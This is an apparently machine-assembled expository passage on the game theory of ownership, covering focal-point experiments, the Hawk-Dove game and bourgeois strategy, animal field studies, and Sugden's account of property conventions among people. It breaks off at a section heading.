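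Focal points proved more robust when the task resembled dividing property. Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues (2013), in *Focal points in tacit bargaining problems*, placed valuable discs on a nine-by-nine grid, with a base for each of two players. Without communicating, each player claimed whichever discs she wanted. If both claimed the same disc, neither got anything. Otherwise, each kept what she had claimed. In some games each player had one disc near her base, and in others neither disc was clearly closer to either player. The table gives the share of the available money that players could expect to earn in the games with two discs.

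| Values of the two discs | One disc near each player | Neither disc clearly closer to either |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 84.4% | 46.7% |
| 6 and 5 | 64.8% | 48.6% |
| 8 and 3 | 51.4% | 45.7% |
| 10 and 1 | 36.9% | 35.0% |

Closeness helped a great deal when the discs were equal in value. It still helped when one was worth 6 and the other 5, with about three-quarters of players claiming the disc nearer to them. When one disc was worth ten times as much as the other, closeness made no significant difference.

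The poorer player's chance of doing better hinders coordination more than inequality does. Isoni, Sugden and Zheng (2020), in *The Pizza Night Game*, designed a game in which the same player earns more whichever way the two coordinate, so the other gains nothing by holding out. Players coordinated more often in this game than when each preferred a different outcome, even when one earned 17 and the other 4.

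Communication also reduced the influence of position. Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues (2014), in *Efficiency, Equality, and Labeling*, let players see and revise each other's claims for 90 seconds. The players tried above all to leave nothing unclaimed, and then to make their shares as equal as possible. The position of the discs mattered mainly when the shares had to be unequal, because it influenced who got more. Schelling had expected focal points to matter more than this in open bargaining.

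### The present owner as a focal point

Possession has much of what makes a good focal point. Other people can usually see who has a thing, generally only one person has it, and leaving it with him preserves the status quo, as most of Schelling's players did with the X. Coming first may help even when the other person cannot see what the first one did. In a 1993 experiment by Russell Cooper and colleagues, described in a 2020 review by Isoni and colleagues, two players had to coordinate on an outcome that gave one of them 600 points and the other 200. They reached the first player's favourite outcome in 19% of cases when they chose at the same time, and in 62% when the first player chose earlier without the second learning her choice.

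A rule that always favours the present owner still creates a large conflict of interest in any single dispute, because the owner keeps everything and the intruder gets nothing. The experiments suggest that focal points are least reliable in such cases. People who expect to be owners about as often as intruders can accept the rule more easily, since they gain in some disputes what they give up in others. Someone who owns nothing loses every time, and so has more reason to hope for a different rule.

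Most of these experiments used strangers who met once, so they do not show how strong a rule could become through the repeated successes that Lewis described. They also made both players worse off if they disagreed. If two players claimed the same disc, neither could seize it, so even the greediest player had a reason to accept the obvious division. An intruder who expects to win a fight with little harm to himself lacks that reason.

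## The Hawk-Dove game and the bourgeois strategy, 1973–1982

The experiments on focal points did not involve fighting. Animals competing for a territory or a mate can fight, yet owners often keep what they have without a serious struggle. Animals make no promises, and they need not have the expectations about one another's expectations that Lewis described. In the 1970s biologists used game theory to explain how animals could still come to respect possession.

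### Why animals hold back

Rival males of many snake species wrestle without using their fangs. Mule deer bucks crash their antlers together, but do not attack an opponent who turns away and exposes his side. The usual explanation for this restraint was that unrestrained fighting would endanger the species. The British biologist John Maynard Smith and his American co-author George Price doubted this, because natural selection rarely works for the good of the species. If a deer that stabbed its rivals left more offspring than other deer, the habit would spread even if the species suffered.

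Maynard Smith and Price (1973), in *The Logic of Animal Conflict*, argued that restraint in fights benefits the individual, because recklessness provokes retaliation and an animal that retreats unhurt can compete for a mate later. They simulated 2,000 contests for every pairing of five strategies, scoring a win as 60 points and a serious injury as −100. An animal that always fought dangerously averaged 80 points against one that fled from any dangerous attack, −19.5 against another like itself, and −18.1 against a "Retaliator", which fought harmlessly unless its opponent turned dangerous and then struck back. Retaliators averaged 29 against one another.

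In *Game theory in biology*, Leimar and McNamara (2023) report that Price knew the Cold War literature on deterrence well, and suggest that work like Schelling's inspired the Retaliator strategy. They also point out that, contrary to a common belief, the 1973 paper does not contain the Hawk-Dove game, the simpler model that biologists later applied to ownership.

### Evolutionarily stable strategies

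In these models, a strategy is a plan for what an animal does in every situation it may meet. The animal need not choose or understand the plan. Offspring inherit their parents' strategies, and payoffs measure how many offspring an animal can expect to gain or lose, so strategies with higher payoffs spread. Maynard Smith (1989) later wrote in *Do Animals Respect Ownership?* that "natural selection replaces reason" in the theory.

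An evolutionarily stable strategy, or ESS, is one that no rare alternative can displace once nearly everyone follows it. Maynard Smith and Parker (1976), in *The Logic of Asymmetric Contests*, defined it exactly. Let E(I, J) be the payoff to an animal that plays I against an opponent that plays J. Then I is an ESS if, for every alternative J, either

- E(I, I) > E(J, I), or
- E(I, I) = E(J, I) and E(I, J) > E(J, J).

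While mutants that play J are rare, almost every opponent plays I. The mutants therefore die out if they do worse against I than I does against itself. If they do equally well, the outcome depends on the few meetings with mutants, so I must do better against J than J does against itself. Otherwise, mutants could build up by chance until they met one another often enough to start spreading.

Every ESS is a Nash equilibrium, because no animal could gain by being the only one to behave differently. Some Nash equilibria fail the tie-break and so are not evolutionarily stable. The ESS definition covers only rare mutants, so a strategy that resists a few invaders may still give way to a large group that arrives together. It also covers only the alternatives the theorist thought to include.

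### Hawks and Doves

In the Hawk-Dove game, two equally matched animals contest a resource worth V. A Hawk escalates and fights until it wins or suffers an injury that lowers its payoff by C. A Dove displays but retreats if the other animal escalates. The table gives the row animal's payoff, with figures for V = 4 and C = 10.

| | Against a Hawk | Against a Dove |
|---|---|---|
| **Hawk** | (V − C)/2 = −3 | V = 4 |
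| **Dove** | 0 | V/2 = 2 |

When two Hawks meet, each has an even chance of winning the resource or suffering the injury. A Dove that meets a Hawk leaves unhurt with nothing. Two Doves settle the contest by display, and each has an even chance of winning. V is the difference between winning and leaving unhurt. Maynard Smith (1974) described V for a bird in *The Theory of Games and the Evolution of Animal Conflicts* as the difference between breeding in the contested territory and breeding in whatever habitat the loser can find.

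Neither pure strategy is stable with these figures. A lone Hawk among Doves earns 4 while the Doves earn 2 from one another, and a lone Dove among Hawks earns 0 while the Hawks earn −3. A population can settle only at a mixture in which Hawk and Dove do equally well. If opponents escalate with probability p, that requires

p(V − C)/2 + (1 − p)V = (1 − p)V/2.

This simplifies to V − pC = 0, so p = V/C. If V is greater than C, no such mixture exists, and every animal always escalates.

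With V = 4 and C = 10, animals escalate with probability 0.4. A Hawk then gets an average of 0.4 × (−3) + 0.6 × 4 = 1.2, and a Dove gets 0.6 × 2 = 1.2. Every strategy in the table ties against this population, so stability depends on whether an animal that escalates 40% of the time does better against a mutant than the mutant does against its own kind. Such an animal averages −1.2 against a Hawk, where another Hawk would get −3, and 2.8 against a Dove, where another Dove would get 2, so neither mutant can spread. The result is the same whether each animal escalates 40% of the time or 40% of the animals always escalate.

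Both animals escalate in 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of meetings. Each fight injures one of the two, and the injured animal loses 10. Averaged over all meetings, this is a loss of 0.8 per animal, which reduces the average payoff from the 2 that a population of Doves would get to 1.2. Geritz (2011), in *Evolution and the Theory of Games*, notes that serious fights are less common in nature than the model predicts. One possible reason is that real opponents usually differ in some way that both can see.

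### Owners and intruders

Maynard Smith observed in 1974 that rational beings in such contests would agree to toss a coin, with the loser retreating at once. Animals cannot make that agreement, but he showed that they can get the same result by using any difference both recognise, such as which arrived first.

In the Hawk-Dove game, suppose every contest is between an owner and an intruder, and each animal knows which it is. Ownership affects neither the value of the resource nor the chance of winning a fight, and every animal is an owner in half of its contests. An animal can now follow a rule that depends on its role, such as "If owner, Hawk; if intruder, Dove", which Maynard Smith (1982) named "Bourgeois" in *Asymmetric games*. The next table shows how animals following different rules fare when every opponent is bourgeois.

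| Strategy | Payoff as owner | Payoff as intruder | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Bourgeois** | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| **Hawk** | 4 | −3 | 0.5 |
| **Dove** | 2 | 0 | 1 |

Two bourgeois animals never fight, because the intruder always retreats. Against them, a Hawk does as well as a bourgeois animal when it owns the resource, but as an intruder it must fight the owner. A Dove avoids injury, but as an owner it only displays, so it loses half its contests against intruders that would have retreated if it had escalated. Bourgeois therefore satisfies the stricter of the two ESS conditions against both.

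A bourgeois strategy can also take over a population that ignores ownership. While bourgeois animals are rare, nearly all their opponents escalate 40% of the time, and every strategy earns 1.2 against such opponents. But bourgeois animals earn 2 when they meet one another, whereas an animal that ignores ownership earns only 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.8 against a bourgeois opponent. This difference breaks the tie, so bourgeois animals spread. By the time they have replaced the others, fights have stopped and the average payoff has risen from 1.2 to 2.

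The bourgeois strategy is stable only if the value of the resource, V, is less than the loss from injury, C. In a bourgeois population, a bourgeois animal earns V/2 on average and a Hawk earns (3V − C)/4, which is smaller only under that condition. An intruder facing an owner who will fight gets 0 by leaving and an average of (V − C)/2 by fighting. If C is 10, raising V from 4 to 12 would give the intruder an expected gain of 1 from fighting, and respect for ownership would collapse.

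Some animals live under those conditions. Leimar and McNamara give the example of newly emerged honeybee queens, which fight to the death because at most one of them can inherit the colony. A queen that retreated would gain little by surviving. The bourgeois rule thus depends on the loser having somewhere else to go, or at least another chance later.

Geritz proves that in contests with roles, a strategy is evolutionarily stable only if each role's action is strictly better than any other action, given what the opponent does. When a mutant does equally well against the existing strategy, that strategy can normally resist it only by doing better against the mutant than the mutant does against itself. But an owner never meets another owner, so a mutant that behaves differently only as an owner never faces that behaviour itself, and the existing strategy cannot gain this advantage. A stable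 rule therefore cannot tell owners to fight some of the time, and must give each role one definite action.

### Differences that give no advantage

Maynard Smith and Parker distinguished three ways in which opponents may differ. One may have more to gain from winning, one may be the better fighter, or they may differ in a way that affects neither the value of the prize nor the chance of winning a fight. They called the last kind an uncorrelated asymmetry, and treated the difference between the discoverer of a resource and a latecomer as an example. They doubted that any real difference is completely without effect, but argued that opponents can use such a difference to settle a contest even if it has no effect.

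The result does not depend on the Hawk-Dove table. Maynard Smith had first derived it in 1974 for contests in which neither animal can injure the other and the one that persists longer wins. If animals ignore who came first, the stable pattern is to give up at random times, and the two contestants together waste on average as much as the prize is worth, so their expected payoff is zero. Nothing is wasted if the first arrival always persists and the latecomer leaves at once, and each animal then gets half the value of the prize on average.

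Both of Maynard Smith's papers describe an experiment by Hans Kummer on hamadryas baboons that came close to isolating the effect of ownership. Kummer left a male with an unfamiliar female for 15 minutes while a second male watched. When let in, the second male avoided a conflict. Kummer later repeated the test with the same two males in opposite roles and a different female, and again the first arrival kept her. Strength is hard to credit for the result, since each male gave way to the other in turn. Maynard Smith and Parker conceded that the first male might have had slightly more to lose, because he had already spent effort winning the female's acceptance.

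The bourgeois rule prevents fights only when it is clear which animal is the owner. Male swallowtail butterflies (*Papilio zelicaon*) occupy hilltops in California, where females come to mate, and a strange male usually retreats when the occupant challenges him. A researcher named Gilbert let two males occupy the same hilltop on alternate days, keeping each in darkness on the other days. When he released both on the same day after two weeks, they fought a long and damaging contest. The bourgeois rule predicts this, because owners escalate under it, and each male had reason to behave as the owner.

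### The opposite rule

The anti-bourgeois strategy, which biologists also call the paradoxical strategy, reverses the roles, so an owner gives up its territory and an intruder escalates. The payoffs in a population that follows this strategy, again with V = 4 and C = 10, are as follows.

| Strategy | Payoff as owner | Payoff as intruder | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Anti-bourgeois** | 0 | 4 | 2 |
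| **Hawk** | −3 | 4 | 0.5 |
| **Dove** | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| **Bourgeois** | −3 | 2 | −0.5 |

Anti-bourgeois animals earn 2 from one another, as bourgeois animals do, and Hawks and Doves do no better among them than among bourgeois animals. The strategy is also stable when V is less than C, and it can invade the mixed population in the same way. The rule a population ends up with depends on which spreads first, and Maynard Smith wrote in 1974 that whichever is established first "will continue indefinitely".

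The two rules are alternatives, like driving on the left and driving on the right. But a bourgeois meeting is not a coordination equilibrium in Lewis's sense, because the intruder, who retreats with nothing, would rather the owner had merely displayed, which would have given him an even chance of the prize. He retreats only because the owner will fight. The Hawk-Dove game thus provides a reason to leave alone something one would like to have, which Lewis's grazing example assumed away.

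### A newcomer with a different rule

A bourgeois newcomer in an anti-bourgeois population earns −0.5, the worst result in the table. When it holds something, it fights a resident that expects it to leave. When it finds something a resident holds, both display, although the resident would have surrendered the whole prize if the newcomer had escalated. Although the newcomer consistently respects possession, it does worse than a Hawk, which ignores possession, or a Dove, which never fights.

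An anti-bourgeois newcomer among bourgeois residents does equally badly. In both cases the newcomer loses because its rule differs from the residents' rule. A newcomer able to learn would gain 2.5 per meeting by adopting the local rule, even if it didn't think the rule fair and had no part in forming it.

The residents have much less reason to adapt. A resident that meets the newcomer also earns −0.5, but nearly all of its meetings are with other residents. If these are the only two rules present, the one that more than half the population follows does better. A lone newcomer is therefore under pressure to conform, but newcomers who outnumbered the residents could impose their own rule without being stronger or having a better claim.

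These figures assume that the newcomer fights on equal terms, so its expected payoff of −3 from a fight reflects an even chance of winning and an even chance of serious injury. A much stronger newcomer would expect a higher payoff. Parker had discussed contests between unequal fighters in 1974, and in their 1976 paper he and Maynard Smith looked for evolutionarily stable strategies in such contests.

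### Why ownership?

The derivation does not depend on the meaning of "owner". The payoffs would be the same if the animal standing further north always fought and the one further south always retreated, provided that each animal was in each position equally often. Geritz notes that neither the nature nor the size of the difference matters, so long as both players recognise it. The model explains why animals would settle contests by such a rule, but not why the rule should favour the present owner.

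Maynard Smith seems to pass over this gap in his 1989 article. Biologists had tried hard to show that a resource is worth more to its owner, and he replied that this was usually irrelevant, because ownership would settle the contest even without a difference in value. He was right that a peaceful outcome does not need such a difference, but the same argument would apply to a rule that favoured intruders, so it cannot explain why owners win. Berger and De Silva (2021), in *Evolution of deterrence with costly reputation information*, conclude that the game's symmetry rules out a satisfactory explanation unless theorists add a further difference between owners and intruders.

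Anti-bourgeois behaviour is very rare in nature. Maynard Smith's example, which Geritz retells, was the social spider *Oecobius civitas*. These spiders live in groups, but each has its own web and hiding hole. A spider driven from its hole darts into a neighbour's web, and the neighbour leaves for another web, so a single intrusion can set off a chain of moves.

Hume had filled a similar gap by appealing to the imagination, which connects a thing more readily with the person who already holds it. For animals, Maynard Smith and Parker appealed to small practical advantages that the simplest model leaves out. They showed that if one side has more to gain from winning a contest of persistence, a population whose members ignore the difference can evolve a rule favouring that side, but not one favouring the other.

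The same reasoning works in the Hawk-Dove game. Suppose that a territory is worth 5 to its owner and 3 to an intruder, perhaps because the owner knows where to find food in it, and that everyone still escalates 40% of the time regardless of role. An owner then expects 2 from escalating and 1.5 from displaying, while an intruder expects 0.4 from escalating and 0.9 from displaying. A bourgeois mutant averages 1.45, the existing population 1.2, and an anti-bourgeois mutant 0.95. Bourgeois animals would start to spread at once, without first having to meet one another, and anti-bourgeois animals would die out while they were still rare. But the territory's extra value to owners would not be enough to change a population that was already anti-bourgeois, because an owner who fought a determined intruder would expect to lose 2.5 and would still do better to leave.

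## Evidence from animals and the challenge to the bourgeois model, 1978–2016

The bourgeois rule, under which owners fight and intruders retreat, can be stable even if owners are no stronger than intruders and have no more to gain. It is hard to show that real animals follow the rule purely as a convention, because owners usually differ from intruders in more than ownership. The most famous attempt to show this began by chance in a wood near Oxford.

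### Butterflies in patches of sunlight

In the summer of 1976, the British biologist Nick Davies was living in Wytham Woods, where he noticed male speckled wood butterflies (*Pararge aegeria*) chasing one another. Some males perched in patches of sunlight on the woodland floor and waited for females to fly through. Others patrolled the treetops. When a patrolling male flew down into an occupied patch, the two males spiralled around each other for a few seconds and the intruder left. Davies then ran experiments, which he published in 1978 and later discussed in an interview with Sridhar (*Revisiting Davies 1978*, 2018).

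Davies first caught owners in a net. Each time, another male settled in the empty patch and began to defend it, so the males from the treetops evidently wanted these patches. When Davies released the original owner, the newcomer always won, even if he had held the patch for only a few minutes and the original owner had held it for hours. This amazed Davies, who had expected an animal to fight harder for a place the longer it had lived there. John Krebs later found that pattern in great tits, where old owners had more trouble dislodging replacements that had been there longer.

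Davies released some owners into empty patches to check that time in the net had not weakened them, and they quickly reoccupied the patches. This shows that they could still fly and wanted a patch, but not that they could still win a fight.

Davies also tried to slip a second male into an occupied patch unnoticed, so that both would behave as owners, but he managed it only five times. When the two males met, they fought much harder than in an ordinary spiral flight, though Davies was so excited that he forgot to record who won. Gilbert's swallowtails had also fought harder after occupying the same hilltop on alternate days.

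Theorists welcomed the study as a case of ownership alone settling disputes, although Davies had not read Maynard Smith and Parker's paper when he began. The economist Herbert Gintis wrote in 2007 that perhaps no test of the theory was more "elegant and unambiguous" (quoted in Econlib 2013). By then biologists had been disputing the study for more than twenty years.

### Heat and temperament

Wickman and Wiklund (1983), in *Territorial defence and its seasonal decline in the speckled wood butterfly*, filmed males of the same species and found that they fought hard for sunlit patches. Contests averaged 50 and 85 seconds on the first two days and became shorter as the season went on. Leimar and McNamara also describe field observations that contradict Davies's main result. When an owner left his patch for a while and another male moved in, the original owner usually won it back after a contest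 in the air.

In 1998 Stutt and Willmer suggested that the warmer male butterfly wins. Butterflies warm up by basking, so an owner would normally be warmer than an intruder. But an owner held in a net might have cooled down while his replacement sat in the sun. Davies told Sridhar that he had not considered this because the treetops were sunny too. His answer is reasonable for ordinary intruders, but it does not address the owners he had kept in a net.

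Kemp and Wiklund (2004), in *Residency effects in animal contests*, rejected both explanations after experiments on two contrasting populations. They concluded that naturally aggressive males are more likely to become owners, and that each victory makes a male more likely to win again. *Personality traits influence contest outcome, and vice versa, in a territorial butterfly* supports the first conclusion. Among males that had never been in a contest, the more active ones tended to win, while age and body form made little difference.

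Temperament cannot easily explain what happened at Wytham, however, because if owners are the more aggressive males, the owners Davies removed should have beaten their replacements. Davies now thinks the supply of patches mattered. The summer of 1976 was exceptionally sunny, and most of the treetop males eventually got a patch. He compared the patches to seats on a bus, which are hardly worth a long fight if another will soon be free.

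A sunlit patch can be worth much more when patches are scarce. Bergman, Gotthard and colleagues (2007), in *Mating success of resident versus non-resident males in a territorial butterfly*, put males and virgin females in a large enclosure with a single sunlit patch. The male that held the patch mated about twice as often as the male that did not, mainly because he saw females as they flew through the light. Speckled woods may therefore respect ownership of patches in a sunny year but fight over them in a dull one. In 2016 Davies knew of nobody who had returned to Wytham to test this.

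### The desperado effect

In *The logic of divisively asymmetric contests* (1987), the Oxford biologist Alan Grafen argued that whether any animal should respect ownership depends on the supply of vacant territories. The bourgeois rule is stable only if V, the value of the prize, is less than C, the loss from injury. Maynard Smith and Parker had treated V and C as fixed, but Grafen pointed out that both depend on what the rest of the population does.

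Where animals respect ownership, an animal that wins a territory can expect to keep it for a long time, which raises V. Respect for ownership also lowers C, the difference between losing a fight and retreating unhurt, for animals without a territory. An animal that would leave no offspring if it retreated loses little by fighting, even if the fight kills it.

Suppose an animal cannot breed without a territory, and holding one for life is worth 10. An intruder that fights has an even chance of winning the territory or dying. If it retreats, it may still find a vacant territory later.

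| Chance of finding a vacancy later | V | C | Expected payoff from fighting | Expected payoff from retreating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2 | 8 | 5 | 8 |
| 50% | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 10% | 9 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| 0% | 10 | 0 | 5 | 0 |

An intruder should retreat only if its chance of finding a vacant territory is above 50%. Grafen concluded that the bourgeois rule fails where territories last, animals need one to breed, and vacancies are rare. He called this the desperado effect, and concluded that small departures from these conditions make little difference.

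The rule would fail even if owners were stronger. In the bottom row of the table, an intruder with one chance in ten of winning still has an expected payoff of 1 from fighting and 0 from retreating. Owners would have to fight for their territories, because a display of strength does not deter an animal with no alternative.

Grafen used the speckled wood as his example of a species in which the bourgeois rule could survive. A patch of sunlight may disappear within two hours, new patches keep appearing, and some matings probably take place elsewhere, so a male that retreats loses very little.

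Grafen extended the argument from ownership to what he called divisive asymmetries. A difference between animals is divisive if respecting it means that some of them, from some point in their lives, will always lose. Adult size is divisive because the smallest animal would have to give way to all the others until it died. A rule that favours older animals is not divisive, because a young animal that retreats can expect to win when it is older, and fighting puts that at risk. A rule that favours the young is divisive, because old animals cannot expect to win later by retreating now.

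Owners win most of the contests biologists see, which is puzzling if desperate intruders ought to fight. Grafen argued that this is partly because good fighters become owners, and partly because many of these contests are not attempts to take the territory. An animal looking for a vacancy has to approach a territory to see whether it is occupied. If it finds no vacancy, it may test several owners before attacking the weakest. A biologist watching it would record several victories for owners and one takeover, and might conclude that intruders respect ownership.

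Grafen therefore distinguished respect for ownership itself from deference to owners, which may occur because the owners are formidable. He accepted that the bourgeois rule could settle disputes over smaller prizes. Male lions, for example, may leave a female on heat to the male that found her, since they will have chances to mate with other females.

In a later model, unequal possessions can undermine respect for ownership even between animals of equal strength. *Evolutionary routes to stable ownership* (2016) examines a strategy called Restraint With Retaliation in a game that resembles a tug-of-war over resources. The strategy is stable when the two animals' holdings are fairly similar, but not when one has far more than the other.

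### Owners and floaters

Grafen's argument explains why an intruder might fight, but it applies equally to an owner who would be left with nothing, so it does not explain why owners should be more willing to fight than intruders. In *From Hawks and Doves to Self-Consistent Games of Territorial Behavior* (2006), Kokko, López-Sepulcre and Morrell tried to explain this difference by deriving the payoffs from the animals' births, deaths and chances of finding a territory.

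In their model, each owner produces one offspring per unit of time. The offspring join the floaters, which have no territory and cannot breed. A floater can take over a territory when its owner dies, or try to displace a living owner. When a floater meets an owner, each either fights or holds back. If both fight, each has an even chance of winning, and the loser dies with probability d.

Let x be the probability that an owner fights and y the probability that a floater does. If m is the rate at which owners die from other causes, f the same rate for floaters, and k the number of occupied territories a floater visits per unit of time, the number of floaters per territory settles at

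n = (1 − m)/(f + kxyd).

More fighting therefore leaves fewer floaters to compete for each vacancy. This changes how much a floater can gain by waiting, and so affects whether it should fight. Kokko and colleagues found that a population can settle into any of four patterns.

| Pattern | Owners | Floaters | Conditions that favour it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete respect | Always fight | Never fight | Owners die early and fights are dangerous |
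| Partial respect | Always fight | Sometimes fight | Intermediate; floaters fight less as fights become deadlier, owners die sooner and floaters meet more territories |
| No respect | Always fight | Always fight | Owners live long, floaters die early and meet few territories, and fights are fairly safe |
| Paradoxical (anti-bourgeois) | Never fight | Always fight | Owners die early, floaters live long and meet many territories, and fights are dangerous |

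A population in which nobody fights is never stable, because a floater that fights can then take any territory it finds.

Complete respect requires very strict conditions. If floaters never fight, each owner leaves only one vacancy, when it dies. A newborn's chance of ever getting a territory is then one in ten if owners average ten offspring. Complete respect is stable only if this chance exceeds 1/(1 + d). Even if every lost fight is fatal, so that d = 1, the chance must exceed 50%, as in the table for Grafen's argument, which means owners must average fewer than two offspring.

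The paradoxical pattern is stable wherever complete or partial respect is stable. Kokko and colleagues therefore asked which pattern a population would reach if it began with everyone fighting, which they considered the most likely starting point. They drew 1,000 random sets of values for the death rates, the danger of fighting and the number of territories visited. The population went on fighting in 398 cases, evolved complete or partial respect in 592, and became paradoxical in only 10. In those 10, the owners' death rate from causes other than fighting averaged 44 times that of floaters. These results show that the paradoxical pattern is hard to reach from universal fighting, but they don't estimate how common each pattern should be in nature, because real species are not random draws.

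Owners and floaters evolve differently because fighting changes their prospects in different ways. When floaters fight more, more of them die and the survivors have less competition for vacancies, so waiting becomes a better option. These deaths also leave owners with fewer challengers, which makes a territory more valuable and gives them more reason to defend it. The original Hawk-Dove game could not produce this difference because its payoffs were fixed.

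Kokko and colleagues then let some animals be born stronger than others. The animals did not know their own strength or their opponent's, only whether they were owners or floaters. In one example without differences in strength, floaters challenged owners in about 40% of meetings. When half the animals were born strong and a strong animal always beat a weak one, challenges fell to about 23%. In that population, 94% of owners were strong, compared with 48% of floaters, so the average floater had a lower chance of winning. Differences in strength could also produce partial respect for ownership where all the animals would otherwise have fought, but the effect was usually small. In one such case, floaters still challenged owners 78% of the time.

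Hinsch and Komdeur (2017), in *Punish the thief*, found another way respect for ownership can build up. They modelled resources that an owner cannot fully control and has to defend against thieves. If some owners defend more fiercely than others and thieves can learn which ones, cautious thieves do better because they avoid attack. Their caution makes fierce defence more rewarding, which favours fiercer owners and still more cautious thieves. Defence can then persist even if it rarely stops a theft in progress, because it works as punishment.

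### Infinite regress

Maynard Smith had proposed a simpler objection to anti-bourgeois behaviour, known as infinite regress. An animal that has just taken a territory becomes its owner, and under the anti-bourgeois rule it must then surrender the territory to the next intruder. If every animal followed the rule, they would be constantly moving and have no time to breed.

This shows that the rule is wasteful, but a wasteful rule can still be stable if an owner that resists while others give way risks its life. The model by Kokko and colleagues includes the breeding time that displaced owners lose, and the paradoxical pattern persists under some conditions.

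In 2014 Mesterton-Gibbons and Sherratt tested the objection in a Hawk-Dove game where the same two animals might meet repeatedly, and where taking up and giving up a territory each reduced an animal's fitness. If repeated meetings were likely enough and fights harmful enough, the bourgeois rule was the only stable convention. Otherwise the anti-bourgeois rule could sometimes survive. Fabbri, Rizzolli and Maruotti add in *Possession is Nine-Tenths of the Law* (2020) that a fairly small population also matters to this result.

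A 2015 review by the same two theorists, which Fabbri and colleagues summarise, covers several other reasons why owners might win. An owner has already learned where to feed and come to terms with its neighbours. If it loses the territory, it must do so again elsewhere, whereas an intruder must do so wherever it settles. Animals may also be confused about who the owner is, for example when one returns from a short absence to find another in its place. With these additions the theory can explain why owners win, but several mechanisms would produce the same behaviour, so seeing an owner win does little to show which one is responsible.

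### Counting species

Kokko and colleagues also compiled about a hundred entries on animal contests, from sea urchins to elephant seals. Fabbri and colleagues summarise the survey as showing that 84 species follow the bourgeois rule and one follows the opposite rule. The exception is the goldeye (*Hiodon alosoides*), a fish observed in captivity. The only other exception Kokko and colleagues knew of was the spider *Oecobius civitas*.

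The figure of 84 is probably too high. In 21 of the entries, ownership had no effect of its own on who won. The 84 seems to include six of these, including the speckled wood butterfly, in which owners did well because stronger animals tended to become owners. Most studies that compared ownership with fighting ability found that fighting ability predicted the winner better. Ownership mattered most when opponents were of similar size, when strong animals had gradually become the owners, or when possession itself helped in a fight, as when an animal defends its burrow entrance.

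However, a study that looks only at fights can miss the cases where respect for ownership prevents one. One study of mouthbrooding cichlid fish left out the 95% of encounters in which the intruder simply retreated. Kokko and colleagues argued that biologists should record which animal is willing to fight as well as which one wins. Umbers, Osborne and Keogh (2012), in *The Effects of Residency and Body Size on Contest Initiation and Outcome*, did this with tawny dragons, a territorial Australian lizard. Size, residency and starting the fight all affected which lizard won, but residency was the best predictor of which one started it.

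Animal studies strongly support the claim that owners usually keep what they have, and show that the reverse is extremely rare, but they give much less support to the claim that ownership alone decides who wins. Kemp and Wiklund suspected that contests settled in a purely arbitrary way might not exist in the wild. Kokko and colleagues replied that finding that owners are stronger does not rule out a convention, since in their model such advantages mostly reinforce a respect for owners that would evolve anyway.

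Kummer's baboons remain better evidence for a convention, because they respected ownership even when the same two males switched roles. But each contest was over a single female, and Grafen thought the bourgeois rule could hold when the stakes were limited in this way. An animal that will never breed unless it wins a territory has much less reason to give way.

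## The return to human property, from 1986

Hume wanted to know why people leave one another's possessions alone. The biologists' answer for baboons and butterflies does not obviously apply to people, who do not inherit their rules about property. Sugden adapted that answer to people in *The Economics of Rights, Co-operation and Welfare* (1986). He explained in *Property* (Sugden, 2005), a chapter of the second edition, that he wanted to find out whether self-enforcing property rules could develop without law among people who care only about their own interests.

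### Driftwood after a storm

Sugden (1989), in *Spontaneous Order*, described an unwritten rule about driftwood in a fishing village on the Yorkshire coast. After a storm, the first person onto a stretch of shore after high tide could take whatever wood he wanted, and later arrivals did not interfere. He gathered the wood into piles above the high-tide line and placed two stones on top of each. The piles were then his to carry away, but he lost his right to any still there after two more high tides, or about a day.

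The villagers kept this rule without any formal means of enforcing it. The rule protected the finder's wood even after he went home and left it on the open beach, where he kept it only because his neighbours left it alone.

To explain such rules, Sugden changed two parts of the biologists' model. Payoffs measure utility (how well an outcome satisfies a person's own wants) instead of number of offspring. Learning replaces natural selection, with people remembering what happened in earlier disputes and repeating what worked. A rule can therefore spread within a few years instead of over many generations.

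Crawford (2022), in *Property as Emergent Order*, explains how learning could start a rule. Suppose people play the Hawk-Dove game for things worth 4, with injuries costing 10, and ignore ownership, so that everyone plays Hawk 40% of the time. Some people then come to believe that owners fight more often than intruders. An intruder who thinks that owners fight half the time expects 0.5 from playing Hawk and 1 from playing Dove, so he plays Dove. Owners find that intruders are giving way and fight more readily, which confirms the belief. Crawford notes that the belief need not have been true at the start.

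### Why possession?

The same process could begin with any difference that people notice. *Spontaneous order* (Collins, 2013) quotes Sugden's argument that it is not very useful to compare societies that follow different rules, since either rule would last once established. The rule that wins is the one that becomes established fastest where there is no rule yet. Elsewhere, Sugden compared competing rules to seedlings in a crowded plot.

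Sugden thought a rule starts to spread sooner if people already know a similar one. On his way to work he crossed a bridge too narrow for two cars. The first time he met another driver there, he expected whoever was closer to the bridge to go first, by analogy with "first come, first served", and he was right. A rule people know from queues can spread to bridges, beaches and fields without anyone reinventing it.

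This explains the spread of respect for possession better than its origin, because people must already have followed "first come, first served" somewhere. Sugden's other arguments do not depend on an earlier rule. One is that a rule must be easy to apply. Suppose people gave disputed things to whoever was more beautiful. Each would have to guess whom the other thought more beautiful, and wrong guesses would lead to fights. Sugden expected people to switch to something easier to judge that roughly matches beauty, such as height.

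A rule must also be hard to cheat. If blondes won every dispute, Crawford observes, everyone else would dye their hair blond, and soon everyone would be claiming everything. He adds that a good rule must settle every case. A rule that hatchbacks give way to SUVs does not settle who goes first when two SUVs reach a junction together. First possession can settle a dispute among any number of claimants, unless there is a tie for first.

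These tests explain why rules would depend on possession, but not why they would favour the possessor. The anti-bourgeois rule, under which the possessor gives way, uses the same information and is just as clear. A preference for the possessor has to come from something else, such as an analogy with queues or the waste of constantly changing places.

People also differ in what they regard as possession. In Chicago, someone who clears the snow from a parking space and marks it with lawn furniture may keep the space until the thaw. Crawford cites a report that anyone who tries this in New York will lose both the space and the furniture.

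States can face a similar problem. *Possession* (Sugden, 2005) discusses the oil and gas under the North Sea. Most of the countries that might claim them could harm most of the others, so they needed a division that all would accept. Several drew boundaries at equal distances from their coasts, a rule of closeness much like the one participants followed in Mehta, Starmer and Sugden's experiment. But the rule gave West Germany little because its coast curves inward. West Germany rejected the rule, and in 1969 the International Court of Justice held that the country did not have to accept it.

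### Loss, commitment and scarcity

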